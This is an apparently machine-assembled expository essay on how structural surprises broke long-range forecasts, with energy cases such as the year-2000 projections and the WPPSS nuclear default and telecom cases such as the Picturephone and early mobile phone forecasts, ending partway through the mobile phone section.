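# Structural surprises that invalidated long-range technology plans, and what they imply for AI forecasts

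## What a structural surprise is and how to tell it from an ordinary forecast error

Electric utilities, telephone companies, highway agencies and labor ministries all make long-range forecasts, because power plants, cables, roads and trained workers take years to prepare and then last for decades. A utility that wants a new plant running in ten years must estimate now how much electricity its customers will use then. The forecast horizon is the number of years between the date a forecast is made and the date it is about. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002), a review of old forecasts of American energy use, defines long-term forecasts as those with horizons of more than two decades.

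Long-range forecasts often miss. Sometimes the forecaster used a wrong number. In other cases, people, firms or governments began to behave in a new way that the forecaster's model could not represent, and this kind of change is a structural surprise. The difference matters to anyone who has to build something based on a forecast, because better data can correct a wrong number, but past data describe a system that may have since changed. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) raise the same problem, since many of them extend recent trends into years when laws, institutions and habits may be different.

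### One miss, three possible causes

Take an invented region that used 100 terawatt-hours of electricity last year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). Its planner wants the figure for twenty years from now. Past records suggest a relationship: electricity use rises with economic output. The relationship needs a coefficient, a number that fixes its strength. In the records a 1 percent rise in output went with a 1 percent rise in electricity use, so the coefficient, which economists call an elasticity, is 1. The planner also needs an input, a value that comes from outside the model, and here that is the region's future output. Government economists expect output to double. The whole model fits on one line:

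demand in year 20 = 100 × (output in year 20 ÷ output today)^elasticity

Assuming that output doubles and the elasticity is 1, the utility forecasts demand of 200 terawatt-hours and builds for it. Twenty years later customers use 141 terawatt-hours, 59 fewer than forecast.

In one possible history, a long slump held output growth to 41 percent, and electricity use grew exactly as the formula implies for that output. The relationship and the coefficient were right, but the planner made an input error by using the wrong value for output.

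In another scenario, output did double, but the planner had estimated the elasticity from a short, noisy record. Its true value was 0.5 all along, and 100 × 2^0.5 is 141. The planner had the right relationship but the wrong coefficient, which is a parameter error.

Or suppose that output doubled and that the elasticity of 1 was correct when the forecast was made. Demand followed output for ten years and reached 141. Then the government passed efficiency standards for buildings and appliances, and customers made a habit of buying equipment that used less power. Over the next ten years, output kept growing while electricity use stayed flat. This is a structural surprise because the planner's formula has no term for standards or habits, so no output figure could have represented them.

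| Cause of the miss | Output in year 20 (today = 100) | Demand in year 10 | Demand in year 20 | Old formula rerun with true output | Miss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input error | 141 | 119 | 141 | 141 | 0 |
| Parameter error | 200 | 119 | 141 | 200 | 59 |
| Structural surprise | 200 | 141 | 141 | 200 | 59 |

Nobody could tell these histories apart from the year-20 figure alone, but their paths differ. A wrong input or a wrong coefficient makes the forecast about 22 terawatt-hours too high by year 10. With the structural surprise, the forecast is still exactly right in year 10, when the planner would feel most confident in it.

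Ordinary errors also grow with the forecast horizon, though usually more slowly. In *Econometric forecasting of climate change*, Castle, Hendry and Miller describe a quantity that grows 2 percent a year when the forecaster expected 1.6 percent. After five years the forecast is 2 percent too low. By the same arithmetic, it is between 7 and 8 percent too low after twenty years.

### Rerunning the old model

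To sort misses, a forecaster can rerun the old model with the input values that actually occurred and see how much of the error remains. In the invented region, if a slump caused the miss, putting the actual output into the old formula removes all of it. If the miss remains, the model itself was wrong. The forecaster can then tell a bad coefficient from a changed system by estimating the elasticity again, more carefully, using only records up to the day of the forecast. If the better estimate is 0.5, the planner made a parameter error, but if it is still 1, the system changed after the forecast.

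Craig and colleagues come close to such a rerun with a 1979 forecast by the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson, which got energy prices for 2000 about right but overestimated American energy use by more than 60 percent. The comparison is only a partial rerun because prices are just one input, and a wrong guess about economic growth could account for some of the error.

The test has a weakness, which the invented region also illustrates. An analyst who looked only at the first and last years of the structural history would calculate an elasticity of 0.5, put it into the old formula, and reproduce the 141 exactly, so the structural change would look like a parameter error. The true elasticity was 1 in the first decade and 0 in the second. The mistake would show up by year 30, for which the repaired formula gives 168 terawatt-hours. Actual demand would be 141 if the standards kept holding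 it flat, or 200 if their effect had run out and demand followed output again.

A forecast can also match the outcome because of a false input. Craig and colleagues report that Sanstad, Koomey and Laitner took forecasts from 1980 and got the correct energy use for 2000 by putting in energy prices several times higher than the real ones. The three blamed the models' inability to treat technical change as something that happens within the economy. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made a similar point about earth science models in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They observed that differently built models can always give the same output, so a good fit does not prove that the structure is right.

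Forecasters can even make the absorbing of change into a method. The economist Robert Lucas, whose *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) is better known for another argument, described a technique by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott in which the coefficient takes a small random step every period:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + ξ(t)

Here θ is the coefficient and ξ the random step. A model like this adapts to almost any change after it happens, and its short-term forecasts are good. Over a long horizon the random steps add up, so, as Lucas pointed out, accurate short-term forecasts are compatible with unlimited uncertainty about the long run.

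So the boundary between parameter error and structural surprise is partly a convention. A reasonable convention is to call a miss a parameter error if someone could have found the better coefficient in the records that existed on the day of the forecast, and a structural surprise if not. The boundary between input error and structural surprise depends on the model. If the planner's formula had included a term for efficiency standards, and the planner had assumed there would be none, the same miss would count as an input error. Any figure for the share of error that comes from structural surprises therefore depends on the model too.

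### Why nobody can validate a long-range social forecast

James Hodges and James Dewar, working at the research institute RAND, asked in 1992 what a situation must be like before anyone can test a model of it and come away with high confidence in its predictions. Craig and colleagues give their four conditions:

1. One can observe the situation.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. Its structure stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
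4. One can collect ample and accurate data about it.

Satellite orbits meet all four, which is why satellite navigation works. Even when a system meets all four, chaos and quantum mechanics limit how precisely it can be predicted, but physicists can calculate those limits.

Electricity demand meets the conditions about observation and data reasonably well, because utilities read meters, but it fails the two about constancy. In the invented region, the structure changed in year 10, and the elasticity of 1 had held only without efficiency standards, a condition the planner never saw vary. Craig and colleagues conclude that long-range energy forecasts in general fail both constancy conditions because behavior and institutions evolve. That reason applies just as well to telephones, roads and jobs. Koomey writes in *My webinar for DOE + EPA today* that predictions can be accurate when a system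 has a consistent structure and there are no surprises, and that virtually no economic system meets those terms.

The error from a structural surprise is hard to quantify in advance. Forecasters normally work out an uncertainty range from how far past data scatter around the fitted relationship, so the range covers only scatter of that kind. In the Economics Observatory's *Why can economic forecasts go wrong?*, Jennifer Castle and David Hendry use the example of a simple, widely used model of British output as it stood in December 2019, with a range meant to contain the outcome 95 percent of the time. The fall in output during the Covid-19 lockdowns makes that range look tiny.

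Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, reviewed the usual ways to test a model without waiting twenty years. He thought these tests could expose some bad models, but that passing them did not make a model reliable. Accuracy over the first few years cannot rule out a later change in the pattern. Backcasting, or checking whether a model reproduces the past, is weak evidence because modelers choose the coefficients to fit that past.

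These models can still be useful. Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, argued that people can use inadequately validated models fruitfully. Craig and colleagues list seven uses for long-range forecasts, such as organizing data and thinking through the consequences of a decision, but accurate prediction is not among them.

### Policies that change behavior, and averages that move

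Economists have named and studied two ways for structure to change. One is the Lucas critique, from Lucas's famous 1976 paper, which concerns policy. The coefficients in an economic model summarize people's decisions, which depend on what they expect. When a government changes its policy, expectations change, and so do the coefficients. A model that fitted the old policy perfectly can therefore be useless for judging a new one.

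Household spending was one of Lucas's own illustrations, though the numbers here are invented. Suppose households spend 90 percent of any income they regard as lasting and save the rest, along with any windfall. If half of the variation in income is temporary, an economist comparing spending with income will measure a coefficient of 0.45. If a new policy then removes most of the temporary variation, so that nine tenths of what remains is lasting, the measured coefficient rises to 0.81, although no household has changed its tastes. Electricity planners can face the same problem, because people turn the heating down in response to a surcharge for one winter but insulate the house if the surcharge is permanent.

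Hendry's work concerns location shifts, which Castle and Hendry define as unexpected changes in the average value of a series. Suppose unemployment in a town has averaged 5 percent for decades, and whenever it moved away from that average, half of the gap closed within a year. Then the largest employer leaves, and the average becomes 8 percent. With unemployment at 8 percent, a model fitted to the old data will forecast 6.5 percent for the next year. Unemployment is still 8 percent that year, so the model forecasts 6.5 again, and its forecasts stay too low until someone changes it.

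Hendry described a real case to Ericsson (2016) in *Economic Forecasting in Theory and Practice*. The Building Societies Act of 1986 made it much easier for British households to borrow, and for about three years they spent more than they earned. The Treasury's models still assumed the relation between spending and income that had been normal before the Act. The further spending rose above that relation, the more strongly the models predicted a fall, so the forecasts moved in the opposite direction to actual spending. Location shifts are common. *Why Standard Macro Models Fail During Crises*, from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, summarizes work by Hendry and Grayham Mizon that divides British employment since 1860 into four periods with different averages.

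A trend can also shift, and over a long horizon even a slight shift matters. Castle and colleagues simulated a series growing at 1 percent a year whose growth rate then falls by 0.1 percent. The slowdown is almost invisible in the yearly changes, yet forecasts made ten years after it become increasingly inaccurate over the following ninety years. The same method forecasts well when the forecaster knows about the slowdown.

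The Lucas critique and location shifts can overlap, but Hendry distinguishes them. An average can move for reasons unrelated to expectations about policy, and the responses that matter for policy may stay the same when it does. *Seeing into the Future* (Castle and Hendry, 2019) describes the usual repair for a location shift, a much cruder one called "intercept correction", which adds the latest forecast error to the model's constant. This brings the forecast back in line with the data, but the model still contains nothing about credit laws or departed employers. One altered number has absorbed a structural change, as the elasticity of 0.5 did in the invented region.

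### Unmodeled does not mean unforeseeable

A structural surprise is an event that a forecasting model doesn't account for, whether or not people could have foreseen it. In *New Approaches in Economic Forecasting*, Hendry imagines a rocket that is due to reach the moon on the fourth of July until a meteor knocks it off course. The forecast is badly wrong, but neither Newton's theory nor the people who applied it are at fault.

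Unlike the meteor, many of the events that forecasters omit are ones they expect. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) bases the main projection in its Annual Energy Outlook on the assumption that current laws will stay as they are and temporary policies will expire on schedule. Nobody at the agency believes that Congress will stop legislating, but the assumption makes the projection a useful baseline. It also means that the projection excludes any new law. Ascher calls such forecasts conditional projections and notes that their conditions rarely hold precisely, so a reader has to decide whether a miss of this kind is a forecasting failure at all.

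In other cases outsiders saw what the standard models left out. Before the oil embargo of 1973, planners at the oil company Shell had worked through scenarios in which a few producing countries gained power over the market. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins sketched a low path for American energy use that came very close to the actual total for 2000. Craig and colleagues write that people could see that something like the embargo might happen, but could not be certain that it would, or when. It is also easy in hindsight to overlook the many outsiders who turned out to be wrong. Lovins's projection was more than a lucky guess, because he based it on engineering calculations about efficiency.

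Forecasts can also help cause the change that makes them wrong. If a projection of runaway demand alarms a government into passing efficiency standards, the projection will be wrong, but it will have served its purpose. Craig and colleagues call this perhaps the most interesting reason for a model to fail.

Castle and Hendry reasonably argue that forecasters should not reproach themselves for failing to foresee a war or a pandemic, but should avoid repeating the same error once the shift appears in the data. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, kept projecting a return to pre-2008 productivity growth long after that growth had stopped. A method that adjusts quickly to recent data would have cut the typical error to a third of its size.

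### Which evidence answers which question

Case histories are the best evidence on how structural surprises happen, because they can establish what the planners assumed, what changed and who noticed. They are poor evidence on how often such surprises happen, since people write up the spectacular failures. A long enough history does show whether a weakness persists. *A History of Energy Forecasting in Economics* (Missemer and Ferrari, 2024) finds that most of the extrapolation techniques in use from the mid-nineteenth century to the 1970s had lasting trouble with structural change.

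Estimating how often forecasts fail requires a forecast audit, which compares a large set of past forecasts with what happened. An audit can measure how big the misses are, how fast they grow with the horizon and whether they are mostly in one direction. It usually cannot explain the misses, and it counts a forecast that was right by luck as a success. For example, a 1963 American study got energy use in 1980 about right because growth ran above its forecast in the 1960s and far below it after the 1973 oil embargo.

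Error decompositions rerun old models with the true inputs, across many forecasts, to estimate how much of the error better inputs would have removed. The remaining error includes parameter errors as well as structural surprises. Some structural surprises are also counted as input errors. If the slump in the invented region happened because a trading partner's political system collapsed, the electricity planner would record an input error, but the economists who supplied the output figure would have met a structural surprise.

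## Case histories from energy

### Forecasts for the year 2000

Energy forecasters in the 1960s and 1970s often chose 2000 as their end point because it was a round number, and dozens of their forecasts can now be checked. When Craig and colleagues plotted actual American energy use in 2000 on a government graph of such forecasts, it fell at the very bottom of the range, lower than almost any of the forecasters had thought plausible.

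The last official forecast of US energy use before the 1973 oil embargo was nearly twice actual use. *United States energy through the year 2000* (Dupree and West, 1972) projected for the Interior Department that the country would use 201 exajoules of primary energy in 2000, but it used 103. (An exajoule is about 278 terawatt-hours, and primary energy counts fuels before power plants turn some of them into electricity.) Dupree and West expected growth of 3.6 percent a year, close to the rate of the previous two decades. Measured from the 1972 level implied by their forecast, energy use grew only a little over 1 percent a year.

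Poor data do not explain the miss. Dupree and West worked for the department that compiled the country's fuel statistics, and according to the abstract of West's account of their methods, perhaps nobody knew the strengths and weaknesses of those data better. They were focused on supply. In *United States Energy Through The Year 2000 (Revised)*, Dupree (1975) recalled that the problem visible in 1972 was the country's declining ability to meet its energy needs domestically, since oil production had peaked in 1970 and environmental rules were holding back coal. In the revision, Dupree allowed for higher prices and new government policies and lowered the figure for 2000 to 172 exajoules, which removed only about 30 percent of the eventual error.

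The engineer Chauncey Starr illustrated the reasoning behind long-range energy forecasts with a graph of energy use against gross national product, a measure of the country's economic output. In the decades after the Second World War the points fell almost exactly on a line, so Starr extended the line and assumed that output would keep growing at its postwar rate. After 1973 the economy grew more slowly than Starr had assumed. Energy use also stopped following the line, so the forecast would have been wrong even with the correct output figures.

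Another of Starr's graphs showed the share of primary energy used to make electricity. The share had grown by 2.6 percent a year for decades, and Starr extended this growth to 2000, when the share would have been 50 percent. It was actually 33 percent. At Starr's rate, the share would reach 100 percent in about 2027, and power plants would use all the country's primary energy, leaving none for cars or furnaces. The growth had to slow at some point, but Starr did not consider where. The analysis also did not include prices.

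The Atomic Energy Commission, then the federal agency in charge of nuclear power, used similar reasoning in 1962 to argue for building reactors. Its staff extrapolated past growth in electricity use and judged, partly because of optimistic cost estimates, that reactors would supply a rising share of it. Errors in these two estimates multiply. If total demand and the nuclear share are each a third too high, the number of reactors comes out 78 percent too high. Craig and colleagues describe the forecast as a sales document. It was part of a wave of optimism in which utilities subsidized early reactor orders, often with government help. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth in electricity use fell to a few percent a year. Reactor costs did not fall as the commission had predicted, and by the 1980s orders had stopped.

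### Why energy use stopped following output

Starr's line between energy and output amounts to an assumption about energy intensity, the energy a country uses per unit of economic output:

energy use = output × energy intensity

If energy intensity, the energy used per unit of economic output, stays constant, energy use must grow as fast as the economy. *Energy Policies and Their Consequences After 25 Years* (Joskow, 2003) reports that American energy intensity fell by 36 percent between the late 1970s and 2000. Output roughly doubled over that period, while energy use rose by only about a third.

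High prices started the decline in energy intensity, which was fastest between 1978 and 1985, when energy was very expensive and federal fuel economy standards for cars were coming into force. Intensity kept falling, more slowly, after prices dropped, so the decline was more than a temporary reaction to expensive oil. In home heating, for example, two 1979 studies that Joskow reviewed overestimated future energy prices, and one of them projected that households would use 10 percent less energy for heating by 2000. Households cut their use by about 23 percent, even though prices were lower and population growth was faster than forecast. Joskow thinks the likely reasons are appliance efficiency standards, efficiency labels and new building codes.

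The mix of goods and services the economy produced also changed. Manufacturing fell from 22.5 percent of output in 1978 to 15.8 percent in 2000. Within manufacturing, the share of industries that use a lot of energy, such as metals and paper, fell from 26 percent in 1980 to 18 percent. Even if every factory had kept its old equipment, the country would have needed less energy per dollar of output.

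A forecaster in 1972 could have represented part of this by adding a price term to the model, although no one could have known the 1980 price of oil. The standards, building codes and shift away from heavy industry were structural changes that a line relating energy use to output could not represent.

### The Washington Public Power Supply System

In the Pacific Northwest, utilities borrowed billions because they believed forecasts of this kind. Federal dams on the Columbia River gave the region the cheapest electricity in the country, and residents used nearly twice as much per head as the national average. By the 1960s the good dam sites were running out. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dams' electricity, and the region's utilities forecast that demand would triple between 1970 and 1990. These figures come from *Region at the Crossroads* (1978), a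 report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office. In 1968 Bonneville and its customers announced a plan to build 20 nuclear plants and two coal-fired ones.

The Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS), an agency that 17 public utilities had formed in 1957, was to build five of the nuclear plants. It had built one small dam and a generating station next to a federal reactor. A history by the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the planning body Congress created through the Northwest Power Act of 1980, covers the agency's story.

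For Plants 1, 2 and 3, Bonneville in effect promised to repay the debt out of its own electricity sales. New tax regulations in 1972 ruled out this arrangement for later plants, so the utilities had to back the debt for Plants 4 and 5 themselves. Their contracts required them to pay for the two plants even if WPPSS never finished them.

The demand forecasts were circular. Bonneville prepared them for many small utilities that lacked the expertise, and the utilities passed them to a trade group, the Pacific Northwest Utilities Conference Committee. The committee added up all the forecasts and reported the total to Bonneville. Other utilities hired consultants, extended the growth of the last two or three years, or guessed. According to Financial History (2022), the committee collected forecasts from more than 115 Bonneville customers without any rigorous modeling of its own.

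The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, later investigated the WPPSS bonds. Its *Staff Report on the Investigation* (1988) is the most detailed account of what went wrong. The staff found that the committee corrected arithmetic mistakes but did not check the forecasts themselves. If a company was considering several sites for one factory, each local utility might count the whole factory in its forecast. Many small utilities had no written guidance except a 1965 manual, which Bonneville did not replace until 1982.

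The forecasts added up to growth of nearly 5 percent a year. This was less reckless than it looks now, because the region's growth rate had been 6.9 percent in the years up to 1974. The planners had allowed for a slowdown, but not for customers' response to price. Some utilities left price out of their calculations entirely. The same increase is more noticeable when rates are low, but the general belief was that customers would hardly notice an increase because rates were so low. Customers of the public utilities paid around one cent per kilowatt-hour in 1977, so one extra cent would have doubled their bills.

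On June 24, 1976, Bonneville's administrator, Donald Hodel, gave formal notice that without new sources of power the agency could not meet its customers' growing demand by the mid-1980s. In July, 88 public utilities signed up for Plants 4 and 5, which WPPSS expected to cost about $2.3 billion in total. A month later WPPSS raised the estimate by $540 million.

Demand then fell short of every forecast. In 1974 the committee forecast that the region would use 19,199 average megawatts in 1981–82. An average megawatt is one megawatt supplied in every hour of the year. Each of the seven later forecasts for 1981–82 was lower than the one before, and the last, from 1981, was 16,105. Actual use was 15,105. The documents WPPSS gave investors contained the newest forecast each time, but did not show that the forecasts kept falling or that actual use was repeatedly lower than forecast.

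Meanwhile, WPPSS's cost estimate for all five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. By March 1981, when it last sold bonds for Plants 4 and 5, it had borrowed $2.25 billion for them. It had originally expected to finish both plants for that amount, but Plant 4 was only 16 percent complete and Plant 5 only 11 percent. In May WPPSS management recommended halting construction. The banks would not sell more bonds unless the 88 utilities began paying half of the interest. The utilities refused, and WPPSS abandoned both plants in January 1982. In June 1983 the Washington Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had never had the legal authority to sign the contracts. In August WPPSS defaulted on the $2.25 billion, which was then the largest municipal bond default in American history.

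### Which of these failures was a structural surprise

Several things went wrong at once at WPPSS, which is often cited as a forecasting disaster, and only some of them had to do with demand.

The 1974 demand forecast for 1981–82 was 27 percent too high. The gap was about 4,100 average megawatts, more than twice the expected output of Plants 4 and 5. Part of it came from an ordinary, correctable error. Bonneville's staff compared ten years of forecasts, going back to 1968, with actual use and found that the agency's forecasts for many small utilities were consistently too high even one year ahead. They presented this in 1979, but Bonneville made no correction until early 1981, when it cut its part of the regional forecast by 6.88 percent. That part of the gap counts as a parameter error because the evidence was in the agency's own records.

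Much of the rest came from changes that the forecasts left out. Customers used less power as it became more expensive, and conservation became an accepted alternative to building plants. The nuclear program itself caused some of the price increase. To cover its share of the WPPSS costs, Bonneville raised its rates four times between December 1979 and November 1983, to more than six times their earlier level. The rising cost of the plants therefore reduced the need for them, which a forecast that left out price could not show. Price does not explain the whole miss, because the 1974 forecast was already 12 percent too high for 1978–79, before these increases began. Two national recessions in the early 1980s also held down demand, and that part of the miss was an input error.

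Opposition affected the plants mainly through courts and elections. In 1975 a federal judge ordered Bonneville to prepare an environmental impact statement, which took until 1980. Until then Bonneville could not give Plants 4 and 5 long-term backing, and the utilities went ahead without it. In November 1981 Washington voters approved, by a wide margin, a measure that required a public vote before agencies could borrow for large power plants. According to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council, the public objected more to the mismanagement than to nuclear power itself. If so, the overruns also caused some of the opposition.

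The overruns had little to do with demand for electricity. Contractors built the plants while engineers were still designing them, and often had to tear out or alter finished work. There were also strikes and a crane collapse. WPPSS deliberately kept its budgets tight, and by its own estimate the 1981 budget had only a 20 percent chance of being enough.

Budget staff at the Washington Public Power Supply System (WPPSS) calculated that its interest bill depended mostly on construction delays. Their managing director had asked whether lower interest rates would help, and the record rates of those years are still a popular explanation for its financial troubles. By March 1981, 45 cents of every dollar WPPSS borrowed went to interest on its earlier borrowing.

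The court ruling came 17 months after WPPSS gave up on Plants 4 and 5, so it cannot have caused their failure. It decided who would bear the loss, which fell on investors. Plants 1 and 3 had the same builder and the same shortfall in demand, and WPPSS never finished them either, but there was no default because the courts upheld Bonneville's contracts. Bonneville's customers paid $87 million for those two plants in 2020, and the payments run until 2044. The SEC staff correctly name the court decisions as the cause of the default on Plants 4 and 5, but an investor could not have learned from even a perfect demand forecast whether the contracts were legal.

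### Forecasters who came closer

Seattle declined to join the 88 utilities, although its municipal utility wanted a 10 percent share of Plants 4 and 5. An environmental group sued, and agreed to drop the case if the city paid for an independent study of its future electricity demand. The study, Energy 1990, came out in January 1976. It accounted for customers using less electricity as it became more expensive, and treated conservation as something the city could choose. The City Council rejected the plants in July, the same month the other utilities signed. The GAO lists the cost of nuclear power as a principal reason for the vote, so the council was not relying on the demand forecast alone.

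Similar evidence was available to the other utilities. Bonneville had commissioned a conservation study from the engineering firm Skidmore, Owings & Merrill, which finished it just before the signing deadline. The firm concluded that saving electricity could be up to six times cheaper than generating the same amount from new nuclear plants. In its most ambitious program, conservation would cover 53 percent of the growth that utilities had forecast for 1974 to 1995. Bonneville held the study back until October and then attacked it.

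By 1978, forecasts of growth in the region's electricity use ranged from 0.47 to 4.5 percent a year. GAO calculated that with 2.7 percent growth and mild conservation measures, the plants already approved would meet demand until 1995. Actual use grew by about 0.9 percent a year between 1978–79 and 1981–82. Three years that included recessions are too few to show which forecaster had the best model, but the official forecast clearly looked too high.

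The California Energy Commission, the state's energy planning agency, found a limit of the kind that Starr had overlooked. Air conditioning reached homes in the Sacramento valley in the 1960s, and for a while the electricity it used grew quickly. One can break that use into three factors:

electricity for air conditioning = number of homes × share with air conditioning × use per air-conditioned home

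By the late 1970s nearly every home had air conditioning. The share of homes with it had been the fastest-growing factor in cooling demand, but now it could barely rise further. California's energy commission concluded that growth in electricity use would slow, and it did. Electricity use for home air conditioning in the state changed little between 1975 and 1999. The argument put no limit on the other two factors, house size and how cool people kept their homes, so a large increase in either could have made the forecast wrong. The commission's analysis also affected the outcome by helping to bring about efficiency laws, first in the state and then nationally, and utilities canceled orders for many planned power plants.

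California had repeated power outages in 2000 and 2001 even though its demand forecasts had been fairly accurate. Many people blamed the California Energy Commission for underestimating demand, but when the commission checked its forecasts back to 1988, it found that it had usually overestimated peak demand, generally by 5 percent or less. Craig and colleagues attribute the crisis to a combination of events that almost nobody in the market had expected. A dry winter reduced the hydropower that neighboring states could sell, while demand in those states was growing. Many power plants shut down at the same time. Under the state's new market rules, utilities had to buy on the daily market while customers paid fixed low prices, and loopholes let suppliers manipulate the market.

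Lovins's 1976 path came very close to the national total for 2000, and he was right that Americans could do much more with each unit of energy, but the path was much less accurate in its details. It showed energy use falling by the end of the century, whereas actual use grew by 1.7 percent a year during the 1990s. Lovins also expected the country to have given up nuclear power by then, and to get several times as much of its energy from renewable sources as it did. By a rough calculation from Joskow's tables, which use EIA data, oil and gas supplied about 64 percent of primary energy, coal about 22 percent and nuclear power about 8 percent, which leaves around 6 percent for renewables.

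In a survey of nearly 200 energy specialists at the time, those who favored nuclear power and economic growth gave Lovins's analysis the lowest grade for quality, an E, while those who favored conservation and renewables gave it an A minus.

These famous successes, and famous failures like WPPSS, can't show how accurate a typical forecast was. Joskow reviewed two studies from 1979, one by a team under Sam Schurr at the research institute Resources for the Future and the other by a Ford Foundation group under Hans Landsberg. Their forecasts of total energy use in 2000 were only 15 to 20 percent too high. The Institute for Energy Analysis, under the physicist Alvin Weinberg, also expected much slower growth than most forecasters did.

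| Forecast of US energy use in 2000 | Exajoules | Ratio to actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Dupree and West, 1972 | 201 | 2.0 |
| Dupree's revision, 1975 | 172 | 1.7 |
| Institute for Energy Analysis, high case | 133 | 1.3 |
| Ford Foundation group, 1979 | 127 | 1.2 |
| Resources for the Future, 1979 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Actual use | 103 | 1.0 |

Unlike Dupree and West, the 1979 forecasters had seen the first oil shock, and they had seven fewer years to predict. Joskow calculates that they still overestimated the growth in energy use by 60 to 80 percent. Their totals were also more accurate than their forecasts for individual sectors. Schurr's team was about 45 percent too high for industry but far too low for transport, and the two errors partly canceled out. The team expected the distance Americans drove to rise by 38 percent, and it rose by about 150 percent.

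Forecasters who assumed that energy use would follow output had been right for decades before 1973, when their method began to fail. Case histories rarely cover successful plans, such as those for power plants that opened on time and sold all their electricity.

### Gas terminals and the shale surprise

Both 1979 studies also missed a change in how the country would generate electricity. Schurr's and Landsberg's teams expected new power plants to use coal or nuclear fuel, and saw no future for natural gas in power generation. In the five years to 2003, American companies completed about 150,000 megawatts of new generating capacity, almost all of it gas-fired. More efficient turbines were one reason, and a change in the rules was another. Both teams had recommended that the government stop controlling oil and gas prices and rely more on competition. Joskow describes the gas plants as a direct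 but unforeseen consequence of that advice.

Gas prices then rose, and domestic production seemed unable to keep up with demand. During the 2000s, energy companies built coastal terminals to import liquefied natural gas, which is gas cooled to a liquid so that ships can carry it. Meanwhile, drillers were learning to combine horizontal wells with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid. This let them extract gas from shale, where gas had flowed too slowly for ordinary wells to be worth drilling. Production rose, prices fell, and the new import terminals were little used. The same surprise benefited the owners of gas-fired power plants, because their fuel became cheap.

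The terminals failed because a new technology provided another supply of energy, not because customers wanted less of it, as with the WPPSS plants. Similarly, the economist William Stanley Jevons warned in 1865 that Britain's dependence on its limited coal would end in decline, but he did not foresee the rise of oil.

A plan for import terminals is especially exposed to this kind of surprise, because imports are the difference between two much larger numbers:

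imports = consumption − domestic production

Suppose a country expects to use 100 units of gas and produce 80, so it builds terminals to import the other 20. If production turns out to be 100, 25 percent more than planned, the country needs no imports, even though its consumption forecast was exactly right. For the terminal company, this is an error in one input to its plan, the production forecast, even though the cause was a change in how gas is produced. In practice, some terminal owners later added equipment to liquefy gas and began exporting it.

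## Case histories from telecommunications

Telephone companies often have to forecast demand for a service that nobody has used yet. An electric utility can start from last year's sales, but a company planning video calls or satellite phones has no such record, so its planners reason from whatever existing service seems most similar. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network until 1984, greatly overestimated demand for video calls and greatly underestimated demand for mobile phones.

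### A business tool that people made social

Customers used the early telephone mainly for business, and many people thought the telegraph was adequate for that. Calls also took up much more line capacity than telegrams, and critics dismissed much of the talk as "idle chatter". The telephone prevailed anyway because people valued speaking to each other directly. *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) presents this history as a warning to forecasters. The sociologist Claude Fischer described the same pattern in a history of the American telephone, in which companies sold the telephone as a business tool but customers used it to socialize.

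The engineers behind the Arpanet, the research network from which the internet grew, expected it to keep working when parts of it failed and to use expensive lines more efficiently. They did not consider e-mail a necessary feature, but it became the network's most important use for two decades. Odlyzko, in *Internet growth*, adds that neither expectation had come true by 2001, since the telephone network was still more reliable and data lines stood idle more of the time than telephone lines. Text messages also became a main use of mobile phones without the operators having planned it, but accounts of this usually don't cite a dated forecast, so it is hard to say how large the forecasting error was.

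Similar technology can also succeed in one country and fail in others. Teletel, a French service of the 1980s, sent pages of text over telephone lines to screens in people's homes. According to *From Information to Communication*, it used only technology that was readily available in the countries where such services failed, and it owed its success to social inventions.

Forecasting errors like these cost the builders little because the unplanned use ran on a network they had already built for another purpose. Building a network for a use that never develops is much more expensive.

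### Picturephone

AT&T showed the Picturephone, a telephone with a small screen and camera, at the 1964 World's Fair and began commercial service in Pittsburgh in 1970. Around that time, it was among the services expected to make data networks grow, along with electronic cash and distance education. AT&T's sales target is harder to trace than its spending. The engineer A. Michael Noll put the development cost at $500 million in a 1992 newspaper article quoted in NYU Poly Archives' *The Videophone 2500*. Museum of the Fallen, an anonymous website and so a weak source, gives a peak of 453 users in early 1973.

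Noll's *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), the best-known explanation of the failure, drew on market research and personal experience to argue that technology and cost had little to do with it. Most people had no need to see the person they were calling, and for some the picture made a call worse. According to another abstract of the paper, customers responded well to the invention but did not want to use it themselves, which matters for anyone who relies on surveys. Some people objected that it would invade their privacy. Promoters replied that anyone could switch the picture off, and Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion* remarks that they should have learned something from this.

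*Prospects for video telephony* argues that Noll overstated the case, because some people in later trials kept using video phones. It predicts that people at home would use them mostly for routine social calls. Video calling did become common in the 2000s, when it ran over the internet on devices people already owned, so dislike of being seen was probably not the whole explanation. A picture call needs a set at both ends, and according to Museum of the Fallen, the Pittsburgh service opened with 38 sets in eight companies, so a user could make picture calls to only 37 others.

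### The forecast of 900,000 mobile phones

According to a famous story, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives this version and adds that McKinsey thought the technology was not worth pursuing. *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, an article in the newsletter So What?, says the forecast was for the whole world.

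The earliest event anyone ties to the number is an AT&T filing with the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio frequencies, and it does not involve McKinsey. *McCaw/AT&T History* and *AT&T Wireless Services Inc*, two company histories with almost identical wording, report that Craig McCaw, who ran a small cable television company, came across the filed projection in 1981. Neither the filing nor a McKinsey report is easy to find, so the number rests on secondhand accounts, and McKinsey's part in it is doubtful. Motorola, which made mobile phones, also expected few of them. Time's *Shocker* reproduces a Motorola projection from about 1980 of 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000, though it is unclear whether this meant sales or subscribers.

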